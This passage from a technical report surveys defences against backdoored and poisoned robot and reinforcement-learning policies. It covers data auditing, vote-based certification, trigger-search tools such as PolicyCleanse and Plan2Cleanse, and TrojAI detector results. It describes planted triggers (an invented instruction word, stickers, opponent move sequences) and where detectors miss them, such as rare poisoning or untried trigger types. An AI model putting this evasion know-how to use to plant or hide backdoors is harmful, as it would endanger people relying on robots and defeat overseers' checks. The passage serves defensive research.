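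Measurements of signing come from general software rather than robotics. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) examined 869,437 commits (saved changes) and found correct signatures on 33%. That figure includes changes made through GitHub's website, which GitHub signs automatically. Of the 399,520 commits that users pushed themselves, only 9.65% had a correct signature. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6% of 5.87 billion archived commits, and cautions that people who sign tend to be more security-conscious than average.

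There seems to be no comparable count for robot datasets. The software figures are a poor substitute because the hobbyists and laboratories that publish episodes may have different habits from programmers. A buyer should not expect to find a signature on a public robot dataset. With a paid supplier, however, the buyer can make a signed manifest, operator keys and a complete change history conditions of payment.

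## Inspecting the data before training

Verifying every signature on a delivery does not show whether the episodes in it are trustworthy. Someone has to examine the contents, and with a large dataset the team first has to decide how many episodes to inspect.

### How many episodes to open

Suppose a dataset contains k poisoned episodes and a reviewer opens a random share f of the whole set. Each poisoned episode stays unopened with probability 1 − f, so the chance of opening at least one is about

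$$1 - (1 - f)^{k}.$$

The table applies this to the Lego-moving arm's 323 episodes and to the 22,900 community episodes behind the public smolVLA checkpoint.

| Episodes in the dataset | Poisoned | Opened at random | Chance of opening at least one poisoned episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 323 | 3 | 32 | 27% |
| 323 | 3 | 204 | 95% |
| 22,900 | 229 (1%) | 300 | 95% |
| 22,900 | 3 | 300 | 4% |
| 22,900 | 3 | about 14,500 | 95% |

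If an attacker has to poison 1% of the episodes, reviewing 300 is enough for a large dataset of any size. But if three poisoned episodes are enough for the attack, the reviewer has to open more than 60% of the dataset. A clean sample of 300 from a large dataset is therefore good evidence against large-scale poisoning but almost no evidence against a few planted episodes. Nobody has established how many poisoned episodes an attack on a robot policy requires.

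Sampling by source helps in some cases. The 22,900 episodes came from 481 datasets, an average of 48 each. If an attacker uploads a dataset containing only three poisoned episodes, a reviewer who opens one episode from every dataset is certain to see one of them, whereas a random sample of 481 episodes has only a 6% chance of including one. But if the attacker mixes the three with 45 good episodes, opening one per dataset also has about a 6% chance of finding one.

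The reviewer must also recognise a poisoned episode after opening it. If the reviewer does so only half the time, the 27% in the first row falls to 14%, and even watching all 323 episodes gives an 88% chance of catching at least one. A program is needed to detect altered rewards and joint angles, and it can also check every episode instead of a sample.

### Checks that cover every episode

Each automatic check looks for a different kind of inconsistency, and honest faults can set off all of them.

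| Check | Poison it could expose | Honest faults that look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the actions and compare the result with the recording | Observations or actions that someone edited afterwards | Worn motors, an object in a slightly different place |
| Recalculate the rewards | False rewards | A change of formula partway through recording |
| Find frozen or duplicated frames and constant actions | A locked arm | A stuck camera, an operator who paused |
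| Find rare words, and words or objects tied to one action | Trigger words and trigger objects | Typing errors, an object used in only one task |
| Compare the instruction with the behaviour | A different task under a familiar instruction | Careless labelling |

A genuine episode should replay almost exactly in the simulator that produced it if the replay starts from the same state. On a real arm, the joint angles will differ slightly each time. The team can replay episodes it recorded itself to measure the usual difference, then investigate any supplier's episode whose replay differs by more.

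A program can recalculate each reward and compare it with the recorded value, with no tolerance needed if the formula is exact. For example, it reports a mismatch if the formula gives −1 for a dropped part and the file contains +1. If the reward depends on a person's judgement, such as a single success mark at the end of an episode, somebody has to watch the ending and judge it again.

A program that measures how much the actions vary within each episode would easily find the locked-arm episodes in the smolVLA experiment, because their variation would be zero. Bühler and Schutera took the repeated frame from a clean recording, so a search for duplicate images would also match each poisoned episode to its original, if the dataset still contained it.

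Finding a trigger word is harder in a varied collection. In the Lego arm's dataset, "!Imperio" appears in three of the 323 instructions, always with the same action. In a community collection, many misspelt or foreign words are just as rare. The program can rank words by how strongly they predict an action, and the reviewer can start at the top of the list.

The same calculation works for images only if the program is set to count the right feature. In Kalra and colleagues' driving data, the car accelerated in about 46% of all frames but in every frame with the red square. That difference is obvious once someone thinks to count red squares. Software that lists familiar objects would probably report a cup but might miss a square of nine pixels. Testing many features also produces false alarms. If a program tests 5,000 harmless features and reports any result that would occur by chance once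 in 1,000 tests, it will report about five of them.

Bühler and Schutera didn't test any of these checks on their poisoned data. They recommend research on dataset auditing and on finding unusual trajectories, and they leave open how few poisoned episodes an auditor could still detect as datasets grow.

### An auditor for wrong instructions

For the last check in the table, Holk and colleagues have built and tested an auditing program. It works in six steps.

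1. A pretrained video model converts each camera recording into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, so that similar recordings get similar numbers. A smaller network does the same for the robot's joint readings and actions. Neither network sees the instructions.
2. For each camera or sensor, the program finds the 30 episodes most similar to the one under review and counts their instructions, giving closer neighbours more weight. If most of them carry the instruction "close the oven", the episode probably shows that task.
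3. The program averages the embeddings of all episodes with the same instruction. This average is the task's *prototype*. It then measures how close the episode is to each prototype.
4. It multiplies the estimates from the neighbours and the prototypes, giving both equal weight. A task scores highly only if both support it.
5. It weights each sensor by how certain its estimate is.
6. It combines the sensors and picks the most probable task. If this differs from the written instruction, it flags the episode and suggests a replacement.

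The weight in the fifth step is

$$r = 1 - \frac{H}{\log C},$$

where C is the number of possible tasks and H, the *entropy*, measures how evenly the estimate spreads over them. Suppose the only tasks are opening and closing an oven. If the head camera indicates "close" with 90% probability, its weight is 0.53. If the arm blocks the wrist camera's view and its estimate is 55% to 45%, its weight is 0.007, so it hardly affects the result.

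Holk and colleagues measured the results with the *F1 score*, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of bad episodes found and has a maximum of 1. The auditor scored 0.89 to 1.00 on a simulated benchmark called LIBERO. On two sets of real-robot recordings, it scored 0.92 and 0.94, while the best alternatives scored 0.67 and 0.80.

Deleting or correcting the flagged episodes can also improve the trained policy. On a tabletop task, policies succeeded in 73.8% of 80 runs without cleaning, 78.8% after the researchers deleted flagged episodes, and 90% after they corrected the instructions instead. Deleting an episode loses a useful example of movement. But if the team suspects sabotage, deletion is safer, because a new instruction doesn't repair altered actions.

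### What happens when bad episodes are rare

In all these tests, the researchers had given 30% of the episodes in each dataset a wrong instruction. The errors imitated honest mistakes, such as confusing two similar tasks or mislabelling a whole batch, and no test included a hostile episode.

The method wouldn't cover some poisoned data. It chooses from a fixed list of tasks, so it can't audit the Lego arm's dataset, which contains only one task. It has no basis for flagging the marked driving frames, because their actions are correct. If an attacker's planted task isn't on the list, the auditor can't identify it, although it might detect that the episode resembles none of the others.

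Rarer errors also lower the share of flags that are right. In one of the real-robot tests, 30% of the episodes had wrong instructions and 10% had a poor camera view, so roughly 37% had at least one fault. When set to look for both faults, the auditor found 95.1% of the faulty episodes, and 97.3% of its flags were right. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the good episodes. The table assumes that the 95.1% and 1.5% rates stay the same in other datasets.

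| Dataset | Bad episodes | Bad episodes found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot test, 2,980 episodes | about 1,100 | about 1,050 | about 29 | 97% |
| 323 episodes | 3 | about 3 | about 5 | 37% |
| 22,900 episodes | 229 | about 218 | about 351 | 38% |
| 22,900 episodes | 3 | about 3 | about 355 | 0.8% |

The auditor is equally accurate in every row, but in the last one a reviewer would see more than 100 false alarms for each poisoned episode. The auditor could still be worth using, since watching 358 flagged episodes takes far less time than watching all 22,900. However, the reviewer may get used to dismissing flags. Deleting all 358 without looking would remove less than 2% of the data, but that might include the unusual situations that a safety-critical controller most needs to learn.

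The stricter setting that Holk and colleagues used for their main results produces far fewer false alarms. With 99.9% of its flags correct, it would wrongly flag about a dozen episodes in 22,900. It found 99.2% of the wrong instructions. It is unknown whether it would find three episodes that an attacker had designed to look normal.

### Screening data with a trial policy

Some methods look for poisoned records by examining how a trained network responds to its own training data. A team can train a trial policy on the suspect dataset, use that policy to screen the records, and then discard the policy.

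Gong and colleagues tried two such methods on their poisoned offline datasets. *Activation clustering* records the values in the network's second-to-last layer for each observation, compresses them to three numbers and sorts the observations into two groups. If one group contains less than 35% of the observations, the method labels that group poisoned. *Spectral signatures* removes a preset number of records that stand out along the direction in which the internal values vary most.

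They also tried extra training on clean data and Neural Cleanse, which searches a finished policy for a trigger. The table gives averages over nine training algorithms. The spectral figure for driving is calculated from the published average of the two screening methods.

| Task | F1 score, activation clustering | F1 score, spectral signatures | Policies in which Neural Cleanse found a trigger | Change in triggered return after clean training |
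|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0 of 9 | +3.4% |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0 of 9 | +8.1% |
| Walker2D | 0.21 | 0.22 | 1 of 9 | −0.9% |
| Carla-Lane (driving) | 0.42 | about 0.26 | 1 of 9 | +1.2% |

In the three robot tasks, only 5 to 19% of the observations that activation clustering flagged were poisoned. Since 10% of the data was poisoned, picking observations at random would have done about as well. The 35% rule is also weak because clean data can split into unequal groups, for example when an arm spends a quarter of its time carrying a part.

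Gong and colleagues tested spectral signatures, a method for detecting poisoned records, and set it to remove 1.2 times as many records as were actually poisoned. A real inspector would not know how many records were poisoned, but even with this information the method missed most of them in the robot tasks.

The driving results varied widely between algorithms, which the average doesn't show. Activation clustering found the poisoned images perfectly with one algorithm and almost perfectly with two others, but found none with three. Gong and colleagues suggest that a white patch stands out more in an image than a few altered numbers do in a list of sensor readings. Because detection depends on the algorithm, training several trial policies with different algorithms might improve the odds of finding poisoned data, but the inspector still wouldn't know which result to trust.

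For the clean training, Gong and colleagues used the original records that their poisoned ones had replaced, and trained for a tenth of the original time. They then showed the trigger for one step in every 20. The gains were small, probably because clean records don't contain the trigger. Records that paired the trigger with the correct action might work better, but the team would have to know the trigger to make them.

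### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Inspection can miss poisoned episodes, so a team can also train in a way that limits their influence. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for offline reinforcement learning that divides the episodes into separate parts, trains one policy on each part and lets the policies vote on every action. A fixed calculation on each episode's contents decides which part it joins, so adding a poisoned episode changes only one part.

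This makes it possible to prove how much poisoning an action can withstand. Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning action and n₂ the number for the runner-up. An attacker who controls one policy can at most move its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. With K affected policies, the gap is still at least n₁ − n₂ − 2K. The action therefore can't change if

$$n_1 - n_2 > 2K.$$

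Suppose 50 policies control the metal-sorting arm, and 40 vote to hold the part while 10 vote to open the gripper. Each episode an attacker adds can change at most one vote, so 14 added episodes cannot change the result, because the worst outcome is 26 votes to 24. Fifteen could produce a tie. If the attacker replaces good episodes instead, each replacement can change two votes, because one policy's training data loses an episode and another's gains one, so the result is safe against up to seven replacements.

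The argument also works in reverse, so a team can apply it to a poisoned dataset without having a clean copy. If the gap in an actual vote is above 2K and the attacker made no more than K changes, policies trained on the clean data would have chosen the same action.

A vote among 50 policies can be guaranteed to withstand at most 24 added episodes, even when all 50 agree. Wu and colleagues reached that limit for some actions in the Atari game Freeway, where 24 episodes were 0.02% of the dataset's 121,892. The average guarantees were lower, and the table shows them for one training algorithm and the simplest form of voting.

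| Task | Added episodes that an action withstands, on average | Ordinary return, one policy | Ordinary return, 50 policies voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway (crossing a road) | 16.8 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Highway (simulated driving) | 7.2 | 28.9 | 29.1 |
| Breakout (bat and ball) | 2.1 | 97.6 | 60.3 |

The single Breakout policy's return varied so much between runs that the size of its loss is uncertain. The low guarantee in that game is more worrying. The policies often disagree when the ball is close to the paddle, so the guarantee can be weakest when a wrong move does the most harm. A good average over an episode can hide this, so a team should check the gap in its own most dangerous situations.

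Wu and colleagues tried adding up the votes from several recent steps to widen the gap. This helped in Freeway, where the right action rarely changes. But in Highway, counting votes from the last four steps cut the voting policies' return from 29.1 to 13.4, because the car reacted too slowly to traffic.

The team also has to train and run all 50 policies. A variant that chooses how many recent steps to count took 79 seconds for a Freeway episode of up to 1,000 steps, compared with 2.5 seconds for one policy. At roughly 80 milliseconds per decision, the variant might suit a cooling system that acts every few minutes, but it would be too slow for many walking robots on similar hardware.

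Splitting a small dataset to limit poisoning can do more harm than good. If the Lego arm's team divided its 323 episodes into ten parts and trained a policy on each, three poisoned episodes could affect at most three policies. An action that the clean policies would have chosen by nine votes to one would still win. But each policy would learn from about 32 demonstrations, and the single policy trained on 320 already failed half its attempts.

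For robots, Wu and colleagues' method needs a fixed list of actions, because policies that output joint speeds will rarely agree exactly. The policies must also share nothing that an attacker could have altered. If all 50 start from the same public checkpoint and it contains a backdoor, all 50 votes may change together.

### Adding noise during training

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that also covers continuous actions. It adds random noise to every training update so that no small group of episodes can influence the result much. The technique comes from *differential privacy*, a way of training models without revealing whether any particular person's record was in the data.

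For a policy π trained on clean data and a policy π⁺ trained on poisoned data, one version of the guarantee is

$$J(\pi^{+}) \ge e^{-\varepsilon}\,\big(J(\pi) - b\delta\big).$$

J is the average return and b is the highest possible return. The number ε limits how much the poisoned episodes can shift the outcome, and δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. If δ is negligible and ε is 0.69, the poisoned policy keeps at least half the clean return. More noise makes ε smaller, and more poisoned episodes make it larger.

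Liu and colleagues trained 50 noisy policies for each task. They certified that poisoning 7.17% of the episodes in Freeway, or 2.05% in Breakout, would reduce the return by no more than half. They report corresponding figures of 0.008% and 0.0075% for Wu and colleagues' method.

These percentages make the improvement look larger than it is. Liu and colleagues' Freeway dataset has only 976 episodes, and 0.008% of that is less than a tenth of an episode, so the older figure must refer to the original dataset of 121,892 episodes, where it means about ten. Counted in episodes, the guarantee rose from about 10 to 70 in Freeway and, by the same reasoning, from about 16 to 75 in Breakout. The new method also covers full-length games, whereas the older calculation had to stop after 400 steps of Freeway and 75 of Breakout.

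A guarantee about return is of limited use against a backdoor, because it applies to the conditions in which the team measured the return, and a backdoored policy performs well in those conditions anyway. Liu and colleagues also certify individual actions, as the voting method does. Certifying actions is more relevant because it can cover an observation that contains the trigger. The table gives the results for two training algorithms, DQN and C51, at the highest noise level they tried.

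| Task and algorithm | Ordinary return without noise | Ordinary return with noise | Poisoned episodes that an action withstands, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | 20.1 | 16.0 | 102 |
| Freeway, C51 | 21.3 | 15.1 | 50 |
| Breakout, DQN | 385 | 268 | 17 |
| Breakout, C51 | 389 | 103 | 22 |

In Freeway, protecting the policy against 5 to 10% poisoned episodes lowers its return by 20 to 29%. In Breakout, protecting the C51 policy against 22 poisoned episodes out of 3,648 lowers its return by almost three quarters. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions, the same noise level lowers the score from 96.5 to 83.4. The guarantee there covers only the average return, because the certificate for individual actions requires a fixed list of possible actions.

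### Retraining without one supplier

A team that distrusts one supplier can test that supplier's data by training one policy on all the data and another without the supplier's episodes. It then gives both policies the same observations and compares their actions.

Whether this works depends on the observations. The policies will probably agree on the team's own recordings, because the trigger isn't there. The supplier's recordings are more useful because they include any episodes that teach the trigger. If six of the supplier's 2,000 episodes teach the arm to open the gripper beside a yellow sticker, the policy trained on everything will tend to open the gripper in those six, while the policy trained without them should keep it closed.

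Six episodes are 0.3% of the delivery, so an average over all 2,000 would barely change. The team should rank the episodes by disagreement and watch the highest-ranked ones. It also needs to know how much two policies differ by chance, which it can measure by training twice on the full dataset with different random starting values.

The two policies can disagree even when the supplier is honest. The supplier may be the only one that recorded a certain part or worked under a certain lamp, and a policy trained without those episodes will behave differently there. The policies may also agree on poisoned data if the attacker left the actions correct, as in the marked driving frames, or if one person uploaded poisoned episodes through two accounts, since removing one account leaves the other's episodes in training.

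With four suppliers, the comparison takes five training runs, plus one to measure chance differences. Hugging Face's third community collection has 235 contributors, so the comparison would take 236 runs, plus the extra one. The team could instead sort the contributors into ten groups, leave out one group at a time, and divide further only the groups that produce a suspicious difference.

The voting method can also divide the data by supplier, training a separate policy on each supplier's episodes. A malicious supplier then controls only one vote, however many episodes it poisons, and cannot change any action that wins by at least three votes. However, each policy learns only from the episodes that one supplier recorded.

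There seems to be no published test of the leave-one-out comparison on a poisoned robot policy. A team can run its own test by asking a colleague to plant a few episodes in a copy of the dataset that pair a harmless signal with a harmless response, such as a brief pause when a green card is visible. If the comparison doesn't rank those episodes near the top, the team has no reason to expect that it would rank an attacker's episodes there.

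## Searching the trained policy for a trigger

If a buyer receives a policy without its training data, or still has doubts after inspecting the data, an auditor can search the policy itself for an input that makes it misbehave. How well this works depends on what the supplier hands over and what kind of trigger the auditor thinks to look for.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What the auditor can do | What is still missing |
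|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | Run the policy in a simulator, vary what it meets and record its return | Any hint about where to look |
| Weights as well | Calculate which change to an input pushes the policy towards a given action, or compare the weights with those of known clean and poisoned policies | Realistic inputs to start from |
| Weights, clean data and a trusted simulator | Try a suspected trigger in genuine scenes, measure the damage and train clean policies for comparison | Certainty that the search covered the right kind of trigger |

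Even an auditor who sees only the policy's behaviour needs a simulator, and it should not come from the policy's supplier. In the Daze attack described earlier, the tampered simulator lets the arm keep its part when it obeys the trigger. An auditor using that simulator would not see the return fall and would miss the trigger.

### Trigger search as an optimisation

The auditor doesn't know the trigger, but can usually say what it would do, which is to make the policy fail. Let x₁ to x_T be whatever the auditor puts in front of the policy over T steps, and r_t the reward that the policy earns at step t. The search then looks for

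$$\max_{x_1, \dots, x_T} \; \text{average of} \left[ - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \right].$$

The auditor searches for inputs that make the return collapse. If the reward doesn't capture the harm, they can score a specific event instead, such as a fall or a dropped part.

Testing every possible trigger soon becomes impossible. If an opponent has 6 possible moves and the trigger may take 8 steps, there are 6⁸ = 1,679,616 sequences. At one second each, testing them all takes over 19 days. The search is much larger for robots, because their actions are continuous. Each action of the simulated humanoid in the studies below consists of 17 numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 131,072 possible actions at every step.

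The auditor doesn't have to hit the exact trigger, however. A network that has learned to react to one sequence often reacts to similar ones, and a good search method uses partial failures as a guide.

With the weights, the auditor can calculate that guidance directly. For a policy with a fixed list of actions, the usual method looks for one small pattern p that produces the same action a in many clean scenes:

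$$\max_{p} \; \big[\text{average over } s \text{ of } \pi(a \mid s + p)\big] - \lambda \, \text{size}(p).$$

λ sets how strongly the search favors small patterns. The auditor repeats the search for every action and suspects a trigger if an unusually small pattern is enough to produce one of them. This method is called *trigger inversion*, and Neural Cleanse uses it. Neural Cleanse found a trigger in only 2 of Gong and colleagues' 36 poisoned policies. Trigger inversion is better suited to finding a fixed patch in an image than a few altered sensor values or a sequence of moves.

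### PolicyCleanse: training an opponent to find the trigger

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) deals with triggers made of an opponent's moves. It uses two-player games in which one simulated robot races another to a line, blocks its way or tries to topple it. A poisoned robot plays well until its opponent makes the trigger moves, then starts to fail.

PolicyCleanse leaves the suspect policy unchanged and uses reinforcement learning to train a new opponent, which is rewarded whenever the suspect loses reward. In each trial, the opponent acts for 10 steps against a humanoid or 40 against a four-legged "ant", then stands still for about 50 steps while the program monitors the suspect. The pause gives a triggered robot time to fail, and if the robot falls while nothing is touching it, ordinary play probably wasn't the cause.

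For humanoids, the program counts a sequence as a trigger if the suspect agent falls. For ants, it first records 500 runs against an inactive opponent, then counts a sequence only if the suspect agent's loss lies far outside the normal range.

The starting position affects whether a trigger works, so the program repeats the search from many random starts. It labels the policy as backdoored if any search finds a trigger. Guo and colleagues tested 50 poisoned and 50 clean policies for each game and type of robot, and classified all of them correctly.

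A single search was much less reliable. In the hardest cases, only 11.6% of starts led to a trigger for the ant and 36.6% for the humanoid. If the starts are independent, an auditor needs about 25 of them for a 95% chance of finding the ant's trigger and 7 for the humanoid's. Finding a trigger typically took two to three hours on one graphics card, and a full search took about six.

No clean policy produced a false alarm, but with 50 clean policies per game, the true rate of false alarms could still be up to about 6%, by the rule of thumb from the first section. In three of the four games, the poisoned policies also differed from the clean ones in having a network with memory and in having learned by imitation. Some of the difference in behaviour may come from these factors rather than the backdoor.

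### Plan2Cleanse: planning the search

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the trained opponent with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from Go-playing programs. The method builds a tree in which each branch is one possible opponent move and a path from the root is a sequence of moves. The search repeats five steps.

1. Follow the tree from the starting situation to a point where it can add a new move.
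2. Choose that move either at random from all possible moves or from the area around the best move so far.
3. Make the move in the simulator, let the suspect policy respond and run the episode forward.
4. Score the sequence by how much reward the suspect loses.
5. Pass the highest score back along the path, so that later trials return to promising branches.

The area in step 2 contains every move that is closer to the best one than to any other move tried at that point. It shrinks as the search adds moves, so the trials move from a rough scan to small adjustments. The search passes back the highest score instead of the average because an average would hide one disastrous sequence among many harmless neighbours.

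At the end, the program replays the best sequences to confirm that they reliably cause the failure. It needs no access to the suspect policy's weights and trains no network.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on ant and humanoid races and on a simulated mobile-phone network. In the network, the suspect policy assigns phones to base stations and sets the transmission power. One malicious phone sends a series of signal measurements as the trigger. They grouped the network policies by how readily the trigger worked. They ran up to 1,000 trial episodes from each of 500 random starts, and the table shows the share of starts from which each method found a trigger.

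| Suspect policy | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Phone network, trigger nearly always works | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, trigger sometimes works | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, trigger rarely works | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Planning helps most when the trigger rarely works, which is also when an ordinary test is least likely to detect it. Random moves did almost as well as PolicyCleanse on the ant, so the ant's backdoor was easy to set off and the results are less impressive than they look. PolicyCleanse would also have scored higher with more trials. Its reported score for the humanoid with 3,000 episodes is about 80%.

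The method found triggers in an average of 46 "environment steps" for the humanoid and 384 for the ant, compared with 765 and 1,296 for PolicyCleanse. These figures may count episodes instead, because 46 steps seems too few to find the humanoid trigger. A humanoid sequence lasts 10 steps, so 46 steps would be fewer than five sequences, and random moves almost never found that trigger in 1,000 episodes.

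Chen and colleagues also ran the full search on clean policies in every environment and found no triggers. When they added random noise to the rewards, the search still raised no false alarms in 100,000 episodes. It also worked when the only reward came from winning or losing at the end.

A team that finds a trigger can try to remove it by retraining the policy. Guo and colleagues retrained their poisoned robots on corrected responses to the trigger sequences they had found, and the robots won more often afterwards. But a retrained robot may still react to other sequences, and removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance remains unsolved. Rejecting the suspect policy is safer if another is available.

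### Words, stickers and road signs

PolicyCleanse and the main version of Plan2Cleanse vary only the opponent's moves, so they would not find a trigger such as a yellow sticker on the bin or "!Imperio" in an instruction, however long they ran. A policy that works alone, such as the metal-sorting arm's, has no opponent, so the auditor has to choose other things to vary, and any choice leaves some possible triggers untested.

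Words are the easiest triggers to test because the robot doesn't have to move. The auditor can put a word in front of an instruction, show the policy recorded images and compare its predicted movements with the recorded ones. Suppose the language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces and the auditor uses 20 images. Testing each piece on its own takes one million predictions, which is feasible for a small model. But an invented word may consist of several pieces, and one of them alone may not set off the backdoor. Testing every pair takes 50 billion predictions.

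In Bühler and Schutera's experiment, this comparison would have exposed the policy trained on three poisoned episodes but not the one trained on a single poisoned episode, whose predicted movements still matched the recordings about as well as usual.

Testing objects as triggers requires a simulator or a real test cell. If the auditor tries 500 objects in 20 positions and 10 different scenes, the search takes 100,000 episodes. That may be feasible in simulation, but the auditor still has to think of the objects to test. The list would probably include cups and traffic cones but not the plus-shaped piece of foam that made Rathbun and colleagues' robots crash.

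Plan2Cleanse has a version for images, which Chen and colleagues tested on Atari games. It divides each frame into 49 squares, covers one square at a time and reruns the policy on each altered frame. If only one square changes the policy's action when covered, that square gets a vote. Across four trigger patches, 70% to 94% of the votes went to the patch's actual location, although one of these results rests on only 15 votes.

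This version works only on frames that already contain the trigger, so it can't discover a sticker that nobody has yet shown to the robot. It can help an investigator who has a recording of a robot misbehaving and wants to know what in the picture caused it.

An auditor can test a search by asking a colleague to plant a harmless trigger in a copy of the policy, such as a green card that makes a robot arm pause. If the search misses the planted trigger, finding nothing in the supplied policy is weak evidence that the policy has no trigger.

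### The TrojAI competition

The largest public test of detectors comes from TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA. Research teams built detectors and submitted them to the standards agency NIST, which ran them on trained models that the teams couldn't see. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results, including three rounds with reinforcement-learning policies.

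| Round | Task | Trigger | Clean and poisoned policies together | Detectors counted | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Cross a grid without entering lava | Five lava squares in a cross | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| September 2024 | Remember an object and go to its match | A colour pattern on the walls | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| October 2024 | Drive a wheeled robot to a target | Other moving objects that flank or follow the robot | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

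The score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The averages somewhat overstate the field's performance because they include only submissions that passed a minimum standard.

Some detectors used trigger inversion. Others used *weight analysis*, which doesn't run the policy. It calculates statistics from the weights of many policies known to be clean or poisoned, then trains a classifier to tell the two apart. This is fast and works best on small networks, but it needs labelled examples. The organisers released such examples to the teams, although later rounds offered fewer, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned model. A company buying one gas-plant controller is unlikely to have even those two.

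A detector can have a ranking score close to 1 and still misclassify many policies. In the detailed results, the detectors classified about 87% of policies correctly in the September 2024 round and about 90% in the October round. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of clean policies and 90% of backdoored ones, and 1 in 100 policies on the market has a backdoor. Among 1,000 policies, it would flag 9 of the 10 backdoored ones and 99 of the 990 clean ones, so only about one in twelve flagged policies would have a backdoor.

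Performance also varied a great deal with the trigger, which the average of 0.947 does not show. In the September round, one policy triggered by a particular pattern of wall colours fooled 12 of the 17 detectors. Three others, each with its own pattern, fooled seven or eight.

Detectors were also less accurate on better policies. In the October round, they were right about 84% of the time for policies that reached the target in at least 98.5% of episodes, which are the kind most buyers want, and about 94% of the time for policies that reached it less often.

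All these tests used policies for the same task as the released examples. The programme found that a detector built for one kind of AI often fails on another, and that moving to a new kind took the teams a lot of work. A detector's good result on a lava grid is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a robot arm. Researchers have also built attacks that published detectors missed, so a search that finds nothing does not show that a policy has no trigger.

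### Vision-language-action models

VLAs are much larger than the policies in these tests. They also contain a language model, and TrojAI's detectors performed worst on language models. In an October 2024 round on models trained to follow instructions, the detectors scored below 0.6, not much better than guessing.

Most developers start a VLA from a public checkpoint, which helps the auditor as long as the checkpoint itself is clean. Reese and colleagues found backdoors considerably easier to detect when a model had been fine-tuned from a known source, because the detector could limit its search to the weights that had changed.

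An auditor can also search the parts of a VLA separately. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) applies trigger inversion to CLIP and LongCLIP, models that match images with text and resemble the image encoders inside many VLAs. The method found 91 to 98% of the backdoors, about 87 to 88% of its detections were correct, and a search took four to six minutes. It appears to work less well on SigLIP, the image encoder in smolVLA, possibly because of how SigLIP arranges its internal representations.

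These figures do not apply to a complete VLA. The encoder may be clean while the backdoor is in the part that chooses actions, where robot demonstrations have most of their effect.

*TMT* (2026) covers complete VLAs but monitors them during operation. It learns what normal runs look like inside the network and raises an alarm when a run departs from them. The paper reports the best results in a comparison with ten other methods on three attacks, using tasks the detector had not seen. Such a monitor can detect a trigger that no auditor thought to try, but only after someone has used it. *TrustVLA* (2026), another defence for VLAs, also works during operation.

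### Backdoor or ordinary weakness

A search for inputs that make the return collapse can succeed on a policy that nobody has tampered with, because every trained network handles some inputs badly. Reese and colleagues call the exploitable ones "natural" Trojans and trace them to shortcuts a model learns from its data, such as linking cows with grass. Even the clean Lego-moving policy succeeded less often when the invented word appeared in its instruction.

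Guo and colleagues ran into this problem in their wrestling game. Their poisoned humanoids often fell when the opponent did anything unusual, including the clumsy moves of an untrained opponent. The search had found a way to make the robot fall, but not necessarily the planted sequence.

Researchers who planted the trigger can check whether the search recovered it. The sequences Chen and colleagues found for the humanoid were an average distance of 2.5 from the true trigger, compared with 3.7 for ordinary moves. An auditor doesn't know the true trigger, so they need another comparison.

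The best available comparison is with clean policies trained independently for the same task. The auditor runs the same search on each, with the same number of trials, and records the largest fall in return. The auditor then tests every clean policy on the sequence or object that made the suspect policy fail.

Suppose the search on the metal-sorting arm finds that a yellow sticker opens the gripper in 98 of 100 scenes. If the clean policies open it in only two or three of those scenes, the sticker is probably a planted trigger. If a bright lamp makes every policy drop its part, including the clean ones, the lamp is probably blinding the camera. A planted response also tends to be the same each time, whereas a policy disrupted by an unusual input may drop the part in one scene and miss the bin in another.

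The number of clean policies determines how much the comparison can prove. If the suspect were simply another clean policy, it would be as likely as any of the others to show the largest fall. With n clean policies, the chance that it comes out worst by luck is

$$\frac{1}{n + 1}.$$

With five clean policies, the chance of a misleading result is 17%, and reducing it to 5% takes 19 policies. Producing that many takes few resources for a small simulated robot but many for a VLA.

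The clean policies must also resemble the suspect in everything except the suspected tampering, including the same kind of network, the same training method and a similar level of skill. Otherwise the auditor may mistake a difference in design for a backdoor, which is the weakness in Guo and colleagues' comparison.

Choosing the training data for the comparison policies is the hardest part. If the auditor uses the supplier's data and it is poisoned, all the policies will open the gripper beside the sticker, and the backdoor will look like a common weakness. If the auditor uses entirely different data, the policies may differ for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. The comparison will also flag honest mistakes, such as an arm that learned to release parts early under a yellow lamp because the night shift did so.

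The team's next step depends on the result. An ordinary weakness calls for more training data or a limit on where the machine may work, while a likely backdoor is a reason to doubt everything else from the same supplier. In either case, the arm will keep dropping parts until somebody deals with the cause.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be found by any realistic search. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and gave separate results for auditors with and without access to the weights.

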